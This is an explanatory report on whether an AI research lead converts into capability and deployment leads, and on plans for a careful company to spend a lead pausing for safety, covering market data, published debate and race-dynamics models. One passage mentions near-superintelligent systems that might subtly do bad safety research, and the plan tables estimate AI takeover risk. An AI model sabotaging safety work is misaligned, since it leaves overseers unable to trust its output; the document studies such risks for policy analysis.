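# Does leading in AI research lead to leading in deployment? What the answer means for plans to spend a lead on safety

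## What it means to lead in AI research, in capability and in deployment

AI companies compete to make discoveries, to build the strongest systems and to win users, and a company ahead in one of these contests is sometimes well behind in another. This matters for AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, because some people in the field have proposed a plan that depends on being ahead. Under this plan, a careful company gets ahead of its competitors, slows down when its systems are close to being dangerous, and uses the time it has gained to make them safe before anyone else reaches the same point. People in the field call this burning the lead.

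A plan to spend a lead on safety works only if the careful company is ahead in what matters at the time. Influential papers won't help it if another company has already used them to build a stronger system. On some versions of the plan, having the strongest system may not help much either if most of the world uses a competitor's. The plan therefore depends on an assumption about how one kind of lead turns into another. We can test that assumption because the AI industry has had several research leaders, and competitors have overtaken some of them.

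### Some basic vocabulary

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word-fragment that might come next. A program can write whole answers by repeatedly running the model, picking one of these words or fragments and adding it to the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are products built on language models.

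Training sets the model's weights, which start out more or less random. The developer's software runs text from a huge collection through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next fragment, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute means the calculation involved and, loosely, the chips that do it. A developer with more compute can train a larger model or run more experiments to find out what works. This is one reason a company can be first with an idea and still be unable to build the best version of it.

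In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as winning a game or repairing a program, and the training software scores the attempt and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers need a way to score attempts, but they don't have to supply the right answers in advance.

A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the world's strongest. The companies that qualify change from year to year, and in late 2026 they include Anthropic and OpenAI.

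### Two invented companies

Take two companies, Alder and Birch. In January Alder's researchers publish a new way to train language models. Alder now has a research lead, meaning it was first to the ideas, methods and published results that others will build on. Birch has more chips, and by June it has used Alder's method to train a model that beats every other, including Alder's. Birch now has a capability lead, meaning it has the strongest working model, released or not. In July Birch puts the model into an app, and by the end of the year a hundred million people use it every week. Birch now also has a deployment lead, meaning its AI systems are the most used or most relied on outside the company.

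Suppose instead that Alder trains the strong model itself in March and does not release it, but its engineers use it every day to write code and plan experiments. Alder then has a capability lead but no deployment lead, even though the model is in daily use. This is internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own models, often unreleased ones, in its own business. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization", and they distinguish it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet used for work. A model in internal use often has fewer safeguards and wider access than the version customers get. For example, employees may let it read private code or start a training run.

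Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because a model that speeds up research inside a company helps determine what the company can sell later. In Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is AI that improves AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. Outsiders see little of internal deployment because it doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a public product does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies use their models internally. An observer who ranks developers by their public models may therefore miss the strongest model.

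A publicly launched model can also lead on a capability test while being unavailable. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on the test with the most weight in its overall score, with 1,818 points against 1,531 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The firm added that Fable 5, which had launched days earlier, was "not currently available for use".

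A plan to spend a lead on safety depends on the usable lead, which is the calendar time a developer can stop or slow down before a competitor reaches the same capability. If Alder finishes its model in March and Birch would finish an equally strong one in September, Alder has a usable lead of six months. That lead may turn out to be shorter, because Alder's staff can change jobs and take what they know with them, and a thief can copy the weights. Once Alder's model answers questions from the public, Birch can also train a model on those answers, which is called distillation. Losing a lead in any of these ways is called leakage.

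Nobody can measure a usable lead when deciding how to spend it. Alder knows when it finished its own model, but it has to guess when Birch will finish, and Birch may already have an unreleased model.

The last term is conversion, which means turning a research lead into a capability lead, or a capability lead into a deployment lead. In the first version of the story, Alder failed to convert its research lead, and Birch converted its capability lead.

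### Months, points, users and revenue

People say that one company is "ahead" of another on the strength of quite different numbers.

The simplest measure of a lead is the number of months between one company's achievement and a competitor's matching it. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) give the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The gap between the release dates probably differs from OpenAI's usable lead. OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before releasing it. Arbel and Tokson also argue that the release spurred competitors, who could then put their effort into an approach they knew worked at scale. OpenAI might have kept its lead longer if it had not released o1.

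Capability is usually measured in benchmark points. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine benchmarks, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and notes that it may not apply directly to every use. The choice of tests can decide who comes first. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 61 points, followed by its Claude Fable 5 with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 59, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On a separate index from the research institute Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol came first, ahead of Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The margins on both indexes were small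 enough that the two companies could fairly be called level.

The ranking of models can also change within a single index. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firm then upgraded one of its tests and added another, and both models scored 53 on the new version of the index.

Points do not turn into months without a rate of progress. As a rough rule,

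usable lead in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the competitor gains per month.

A five-point lead is worth two months if the runner-up gains two and a half points a month, and one month if it gains five. So if the whole field doubles its pace, a developer can keep the same lead in points but lose half its lead in time. This conversion is rough, because points may be harder to gain near the top of a scale and because it leaves out anything either company has not released.

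Users are the natural measure of deployment, though counts of use vary a good deal. OpenAI reports about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that ChatGPT received 61.35 billion of the 76 billion visits to six chatbots, on the web and in apps, in September 2026. Three months earlier, Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, had reported a share of less than half. Habits did not change that much over one summer, and ChatGPT's sessions were roughly flat over the year to June in Graphite's series, so most of the discrepancy must come from what each count included. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* describes a similar discrepancy, in which ChatGPT's web traffic grew about one and a half times in a year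 while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch suggests that people moved from the website to the app, which the traffic figures leave out.

Revenue is the remaining candidate, and in late 2026 it ranks the two leading companies in the opposite order from use. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter that ended in September at about $17 billion, about 70% more than OpenAI's $10 billion. OpenAI's number comes from an unnamed person familiar with the figures. Graphite estimates that in September ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions and no rival, including Claude, reached 10%.

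Both numbers need some discounting. One heavy user can account for hundreds of sessions. The revenue figures are not directly comparable either. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic counts the sales its cloud partners make as revenue, while OpenAI, in some channels, counts only its own share. Part of the seven-billion-dollar difference may therefore come from differences in accounting.

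Still, the disagreement looks too wide for accounting alone to explain. It also reflects the difference between having many free users and having a large income. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to figures collected by 孙 (2026) in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, and about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses. The definition of a deployment lead, "most used or most relied-on", covers both kinds of success. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had the most used systems, but Anthropic has a reasonable claim to the most relied-on ones, if what customers will pay is a guide to how much they rely on a system.

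The most used product did not contain the top-ranked model either. In November 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models, Artificial Analysis ranked the company second on its index. Similarly, Hale reported in June that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, but Google was seventh among developers in Artificial Analysis's early September ranking (it has released newer models since). Arbel and Tokson write that users do not all choose the "smartest" system, because they also care about cost, speed, style and reliability.

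### What would count as conversion

Judging a historical case requires knowing who was first with the method, who then had the strongest working model, whose product people used or paid for, and how long the leader at each stage could have paused without losing the lead. A research lead converted into a capability lead only if the early research helped produce the later model. A rich company may lead in both papers and models because it can afford good researchers and a great many chips, in which case its papers need not have helped produce its models.

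Suppose a company has the strongest model and then the most popular product. If it already had a billion customers for something else and could have won them over with a mediocre model, its success is weak evidence that a lead in capability produces a lead in deployment. A company with no such audience would provide much better evidence if it had won its users while its model was ahead and begun to lose them once the model fell behind.

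The clearest evidence against conversion is a competitor using the leader's own idea to take the later lead, as Birch did. In Arbel and Tokson's account, Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design that OpenAI's language models use, and published it in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. If a leader tries to release a product but is late or releases a poor one, that also counts against conversion. A leader's recovery many years later is only weak evidence for conversion, because money and patience may explain it, and a developer that plans to spend its lead at one dangerous moment cannot wait that long.

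Companies that deliberately hold back a model need to be counted separately. They lack a deployment lead because they chose to wait, so counting them as failures would mistake caution for incompetence. The question for these companies is whether they still had a capability lead when the wait ended. If a competitor had caught up by then, the lead was real, but its usable part was shorter than the wait.

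The claim worth testing is that leading in research makes a company more likely to lead in deployment, and by enough to build a safety plan on. A single failure would not refute that claim. A handful of famous cases also can't show how often research leaders go on to lead in deployment, especially since people remember the upsets and forget the leaders who stayed ahead. The cases are better evidence of the step at which a leader lost its advantage, and of whether a more careful company in the same position would have lost it too.

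## The argument for spending a lead on caution

To spend a lead on caution, a careful company has to get ahead, stay ahead and then stop, and stopping has to achieve something. The full argument has six premises.

1. A careful developer can gain a research lead.
2. The research lead converts into a lead in the capability that matters.
3. The developer can tell that it is ahead, and roughly by how much.
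4. The lead does not leak away while the developer is spending it.
5. The developer's decision-makers will in fact spend it.
6. The time bought is enough for useful safety work.

### What would make each premise false

A careful developer might never get ahead. Good researchers may prefer a company that pays more, and safety checks take up time that a careless competitor can spend on experiments. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay on what a few concerned employees could do, suggests that if an irresponsible company is leading the race, responsible companies further back should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader could adopt. However, a company with enough chips might not need a research lead, because it could build the strongest model from other people's ideas, as Birch did.

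The research lead might also fail to produce a lead in deployment, either because a competitor has more compute or because the company leads in the wrong capability. Most supporters of the plan think the capability that matters is automating AI research, since a company whose models can do that work may be able to improve them very quickly. A model that ranks first on an index of office tasks could still be worse than a competitor's at designing new models.

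To know that it is ahead, a company has to guess how close its competitors are and how close the dangerous stage is. Suppose Alder believes that it has a usable lead of six months when it really has two. A competitor will overtake it a third of the way through the planned pause. If Alder instead believes that it has two months when it has six, it will release its system four months earlier than it needed to. A company that fears being overtaken will tend to underestimate its lead. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that promising to pause under certain conditions commits a company to acting on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

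A pause can itself cause leakage. Engineers who joined a company to build the strongest models may leave for one that is still building them. When a developer announces that a model is too dangerous to release, competitors learn that such a model is possible. Withholding the model does prevent competitors from distilling it, because they can't query it, but thieves can still copy the weights, and a long pause gives them more time to try.

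The decision-makers may not stop. In September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But endorsing a general slowdown is much easier than stopping alone. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depended on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation. The obstacles included profit, competition at home and abroad, and the White House's reluctance to lose its edge over China. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had put its sale off for the year. Anthropic has made a written, conditional promise to delay, but such a promise doesn't settle what a board will do once a pause starts to cost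 the company money.

Finally, the time may be too short for the safety work, which is mostly alignment, or making an AI system's aims match what people intend. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, the essay that set off the latest round of this debate, argues for stopping as late as possible because researchers could then study, and get help from, AI systems on the brink of superintelligence, the point at which they would be far more capable than people at nearly everything. A month at that stage could be worth many months of earlier work. But the researchers would be relying on systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt, and a short pause might not be long enough for anyone to notice if those systems did subtly bad safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, takes seriously the view that alignment under these conditions is close to hopeless,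 but is not fully convinced of it and allows that it could be difficult but very doable.

The argument may well fail even if each of its six premises is likely to hold. If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance that all six held would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. With an 80% chance for each, it would be about 26%. This calculation is crude, because leads come in degrees and a pause that ends early may still have done some good. The plan could also be a good one despite a low chance of success. Its defenders mostly offer it as a fallback, so that chance should be compared with the chance of things going well without the plan.

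The premises also don't guarantee a good outcome. After the pause, the careful company has a safe system, but a careless competitor soon arrives with an unsafe one. The argument therefore needs a lead of a few months to matter. Mateusz's *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes a thesis on which it would matter more than almost anything else, that the first actor to get sufficiently powerful AI could make itself the main arbiter of the future. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an older essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, instead compares AI to stealth bombers. A country without nuclear weapons is stuck with ordinary bombs, but a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI. The essay makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves so quickly that a six-month gap becomes enormous overnight.

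If takeoff is slow, a safe system would have to protect people in more ordinary ways, such as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities before a careless company's model can exploit them. This works only if very many organisations use the safe system or its results, so the plan would need a capability lead at the start and something close to a deployment lead at the end.

### How the plan developed

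In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a race dynamic in which each project fears that another will overtake it and so takes fewer precautions than it otherwise would. A project with a long lead has less to fear and can be more careful.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed a similar worry, that the last stage of development would become a race without enough time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with good values that came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. This would lengthen the other project's usable lead by removing a competitor. But OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough. By staying there, a company shortens everyone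 else's lead until it stops competing.

According to Alexander, the conventional wisdom in AI safety until about 2023 was that a global pause was unlikely and that people should prepare to use a lead well. Some people were uncomfortable with helping companies get ahead. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four kinds of intervention, and flags the idea as highly controversial. After ChatGPT brought AI to the public's attention, a global pause looked more achievable and the AI safety community put more effort into it.

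*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the options by how much political will each would take and gives a length of time for the more ambitious ones.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
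| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Under Plan C, a company would spend the months of its lead preparing a rapid and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems, which would then carry on the work. Ten years is 13 to 60 times as long as Plan C provides. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Even so, Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

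In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a long scenario that Greenblatt co-wrote. The group recommends its own Plan A, in which an international agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. Its Plan C, called "Burn the Lead", differs from Greenblatt's in who decides to spend the lead. By 2030 the US government can see that AI research is about to become fully automated, and it presses the leading company to pause for a few months of safety work. It does this without a verified deal with China and without sabotaging Chinese projects, and both the companies and China resist.

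The details of how to use those months are still rough. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises notes on what a responsible company should work on in a Plan C world and repeats the original warning that the notes are a very rough draft.

Alexander's essay followed in October 2026 and combined several of these options into a broader Plan C. Under this plan, the leading companies take alignment seriously and agree to pause together. The pause lasts as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that does not take alignment seriously, and they release their system just before that company would overtake them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, with many subtle points to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world fails to agree on a global pause.

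### One company, several companies or a country

The name Plan C has therefore covered pauses by quite different actors, and the six premises bear on them differently.

A third company, Cedar, can be added to the invented example. Alder will reach the dangerous stage in March, Birch in May and Cedar in September. Only Alder and Birch are careful. If Alder can't rely on Birch to stop, it has a usable lead of two months. If both companies agree to stop in March and keep their agreement, they have six months before Cedar reaches that stage, which triples the time available without any new research.

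A company acting alone needs all six premises to hold for itself, so it has to be ahead of every competitor, including the other careful ones. With a joint lead, it matters much less which member had the best ideas or has the strongest model, and leakage from one member to another does no harm. But the group has to agree on who belongs to it and how far behind the outsiders are, and each member has to believe that the others have stopped training. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a formal model in which companies with little trust in one another always race to disaster. Alder could easily check Birch's public models, but a promise to stop training is harder to check because it covers work done in private.

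A country's lead depends even less on any one company's research. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that this translates into a capability lead of about seven months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates the compute ratio at about nine to one and argues that this ratio is the real advantage, since more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments running at the same time. If so, a country with more compute could slow down for a while and still be able to speed up faster than its competitor, so the passing of some months would not by itself use up its lead.

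Parrack considers several ways this could fail. Export controls might stop keeping advanced chips out of China, or China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs apart. If five American developers split nine units of compute equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American developer would have only 1.8 times as much compute as the Chinese project. A national pause also needs a government willing to impose it on every domestic developer, because one company that carried on would use up the lead for all of them. A country can also lose its lead through leakage at any of its companies, including those that played no part in the decision to pause.

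### Whether seeking a lead shrinks it

The main objection to the plan is that a company can't easily try to lead without speeding everyone up. To get ahead, it has to build stronger models, which brings the dangerous stage closer. Competitors also learn what works, as DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's o1, and have a reason to raise more money. If the whole field moves faster, the careful company could end up with a shorter usable lead than in a slower race, and everyone else would have less time to prepare. Mowshowitz defends a version of this objection under the heading "Advancing Capabilities Burns Timeline".

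A rough inequality shows what the two sides need to estimate. Trying to get ahead is worth it, as far as time for safety work goes, only if

v × (months of usable lead gained) > months by which the dangerous stage moves closer,

where v is the value of a month of safety work at the brink compared with a month of it now. Suppose a company's efforts gain it three months of lead and bring the dangerous stage forward by a year. Then v has to be more than four. Alexander's point about working with very advanced AI is a reason to think that v is large. The inequality is generous to the plan, however, because it treats all months alike. Governments, universities and the public can use a month before the dangerous stage to write laws or repair software, but only the company itself can use a month of its own lead.

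If the lead gained is zero or negative, the plan fails whatever the value of v. So the dispute is partly about how much harder competitors try when a careful company is in front, which is a question of psychology and markets.

One reply is that competitors would race anyway, so if several companies are close together, one company's withdrawal might delay the dangerous stage very little. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, adds that precautions such as delay and heavy monitoring cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker thinks that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and all of them would adopt riskier strategies. This reply is plausible for a single company, but every company can reason the same way about its own small contribution, and those contributions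 together make up the race.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) compares Plan C with an openly nationalist call for America to build powerful AI first, and argues that the two are much the same in practice. People in both camps believe they are the good side, so they speed up to have time to do good things before the bad side catches up. A company's belief that it is careful doesn't distinguish it from a competitor with the same belief. If Alder and Birch each see the other as reckless, both will try to get ahead. They can't both succeed, and both will reach the dangerous stage sooner.

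*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply to Vitalik in which Alexander says that the first choice is a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and the second is a pause worked out among the most careful companies. Alexander accepts that the companies may fail to agree. That ranking answers the charge that supporters of Plan C prefer to race, but it doesn't establish how much racing is justified in the meantime.

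The objection applies most strongly to a careful company that is still catching up. Its progress puts pressure on the leaders now, and it may never have a lead to spend. A company that is already in front can protect its usable lead without speeding anyone up, for example by tightening its security or publishing less about its methods. A country whose lead consists mainly of chips can also slow down without racing first. Alexander wants careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, which covers both extending a lead and guarding one, and the objection applies mainly to extending it.

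### Stopping alone, or seeking an international slowdown first

In *Against SURA*, Alexander opposes a different strategy, "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Alexander defines it, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its competitors to continue, and its employees should quit whatever their role. A country in the same position should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own. Alexander objects that this gives up the chance of carrying out Plan C for little or no extra chance of a global pause. An essay in Time describes the underlying worry that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future.

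Irving replies that Alexander has picked a weak version of stopping alone. In Irving's version, a frontier developer announces that it has stopped training stronger models, defines the pause in whatever way suits its teams, and moves staff to alignment work and products. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training. This would also use up lead time, but early and as a signal to others. A company with a usable lead of six months could try such a pause for two months and still have about four left, if little leaked out in the meantime. Alexander's plan would keep all six for the end, when safety work may be most productive but persuading anyone else to stop may be hardest. Mowshowitz thinks extreme forms of stopping alone could damage Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it on balance, though he says he is unsure.

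Whether a pause comes too early depends on how close the danger is. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, and on that view a company that paused today would waste its lead. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of stopping too much is tiny compared with the risk of stopping too little, and that a world that had stopped AI development would be unlikely to forget to restart it.

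Others would put an international slowdown first. In 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* recounts an old objection from a post by Alexander that, without such coordination, safety advocates would mostly slow down the United States and people elsewhere would develop advanced AI first. An agreement that bound every country would remove that problem, if countries could check that the others were complying.

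*Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a proposal for making an agreement hold. An interdisciplinary working group studied a case in which world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating reasonably quickly. The group concluded that a pause of at least ten years would be feasible in that case. Manufacturers would stop making chips suitable for training frontier models, and over time countries would replace most or all existing ones with chips that can run approved models but are of little practical use for training new ones. The group assumed that leaders would be willing, which supporters of Plan C doubt. So does Roetzer, a commentator quoted by the trade blog SmarterX as doubting that Plan A is the viable option.

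Almost everyone in this debate would prefer a verified global slowdown to a race for a few months' lead, so the practical disagreement is about what to do before a slowdown is in place. Some work, such as alignment research, helps both with reaching a slowdown and with building a lead to spend on caution. But the two plans can also conflict. In AI 2040's Plan A, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, partly so that no single project gets far ahead. A careful company that joined would deliberately give up its research lead, and if the agreement later collapsed, it would have very little lead left to spend on caution.

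## How much safety a lead buys in models of an AI race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of Bostrom's point that a project with a long lead can take more care. It models a race to build the first powerful AI in which any team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, how many precautions the leader takes depends on the size of its lead and on how much the runner-up minds losing. In 2026, economists published models in which companies watch each other and change speed. Two other researchers had people play a simple version of the race with money at stake.

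### Safety as lead divided by enmity

Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c + (1 − s),

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Armstrong and colleagues write the score as c − s, which ranks the teams in the same order because the two versions differ by exactly 1 for every team.

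The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and Alder is ahead of Birch by Δ. Alder wants to win with as much safety as possible, because it would lose the prize if there were a disaster. But if Alder takes too many precautions, Birch could overtake it by taking fewer.

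If Alder chooses safety s, Birch can win only by choosing a safety below s − Δ. Birch's AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, so undercutting Alder is worth about s − Δ to Birch. If Birch lets Alder win, Alder's AI works with probability s and Birch gets 1 − e when it does, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. So Birch undercuts if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

Alder can therefore choose safety up to the smaller of 1 and Δ/e without giving Birch a reason to undercut it. This matches the paper, where the top team's safety is Δ/e, capped at 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

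With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, Alder's safety is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. To win, Birch would have to cut its own safety below 0.4, and winning would then be worth at most 0.4 to it. Letting Alder win is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so Birch gains nothing by undercutting. If Alder tried for a safety of 0.9, Birch could win with a safety just under 0.5. Winning would then be worth just under 0.5 to Birch, which is more than the 0.45 it would get from losing, so Birch would undercut Alder.

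Halving the enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. The e in the derivation is Birch's enmity, and Alder's own doesn't enter the calculation. This is easy to miss because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. Given the same lead and the same runner-up, the most safety a leader can choose without risking defeat is the same whether it cares deeply about safety or only wants the prize.

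### When only part of the lead converts

The lead in this formula is a capability lead. To apply the formula to a company that is ahead in research, let R be its research lead and k the share of R that becomes a capability lead. Then

safety = the smaller of 1 and (k × R ÷ e).

This report adds the conversion factor k to the paper's model. If Alder has a research lead of 0.4, enmity is 0.5 and the whole lead converts, safety is 0.8 as before. If only half of the lead converts, Alder's capability lead is 0.2, its safety falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster triples from 20% to 60%.

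If Alder's research lead is very large, Alder can be completely safe even if it keeps only half of that lead. Half of a lead of 1.2, for example, is 0.6, which is more than the enmity of 0.5. If Birch uses Alder's ideas to overtake it, k is negative and Alder has no lead to spend on safety.

Alder may not know k either. Suppose it believes that its whole research lead of 0.4 has converted and settles on a safety of 0.8, when its capability lead is really 0.2. Birch can now win with a safety of just under 0.6, which is better for it than the 0.4 it would get from losing. If Alder has no chance to respond, Birch wins and the chance of disaster is a little over 40%. This is lower than the 60% it would have been if Alder had known its true position, because Birch, too, takes as many precautions as it can while still winning. People who want a careful company to spend its lead on safety usually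 think that its competitors are more reckless than that, which the model doesn't allow for.

### More teams, and more knowledge about them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk over many possible races. They give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

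| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |

Extra teams always increase the risk when capabilities are public or when nobody knows them (unless the risk is zero either way). When capabilities are public, this is because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so it falls from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five. Extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

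The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a result that surprised the researchers. Each team must then weigh the slightly better chance of winning that comes from taking risks against the extra danger if it wins. With two teams and the numbers in the table, complete safety is the better choice. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. Teams that know everyone's capability take risks when the top two are close. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the numbers. With two teams, µ = 2 and enmity of 1, the risk is 33% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's.

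This result is a problem for a plan to spend a lead on safety, because the leader has to know that it is ahead. But the figures in the table are averages over close and lopsided races. When capabilities are public, a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe.

### Races in which companies can react

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and never see what the other teams do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each change their speed at any moment, within a range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than racing. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end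 their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its competitor's.

If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, and the firms can instead keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. The boundaries, for risk expressed as a single effective rate, are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how fast its competitor's progress lowers them. In one of their examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, so both outcomes are possible.

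In that example, the leader starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the speed of the threshold while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Under pacing, the follower then slows down too and both firms stay safe from then on, so it was worthwhile for the leader to use up its whole lead.

But if the follower would keep racing whatever the leader did, slowing down would give the leader only a short safe period before it had to race with no lead. Per unit of the leader's initial profits, slowing down is worth 0.3396 and racing straight away is worth 0.3448, so it races, though the difference is only about 1.5%. Firms in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. A company that put even a small value on safety for its own sake might accept the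 1.5% loss from slowing down.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, until it deploys its model. A firm that has promised to pace but secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its competitor finds out. If the threshold moves at half racing speed and progress stays hidden for six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of racing. At intermediate risk, pacing can therefore survive only if L is below some maximum. At low risk it fails however short the delay is, and at high enough risk it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay.

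So information about competitors makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can start racing if it catches its competitor cheating, and that threat keeps both firms slow. In the 2013 model, information makes the race more dangerous because a team can use it only to work out how many precautions to drop. A pause lasting months is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, since competitors have time to notice it and respond.

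Visibility matters even more if stopping is permanent, as it is in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

### The number of companies, and what one of them can do alone

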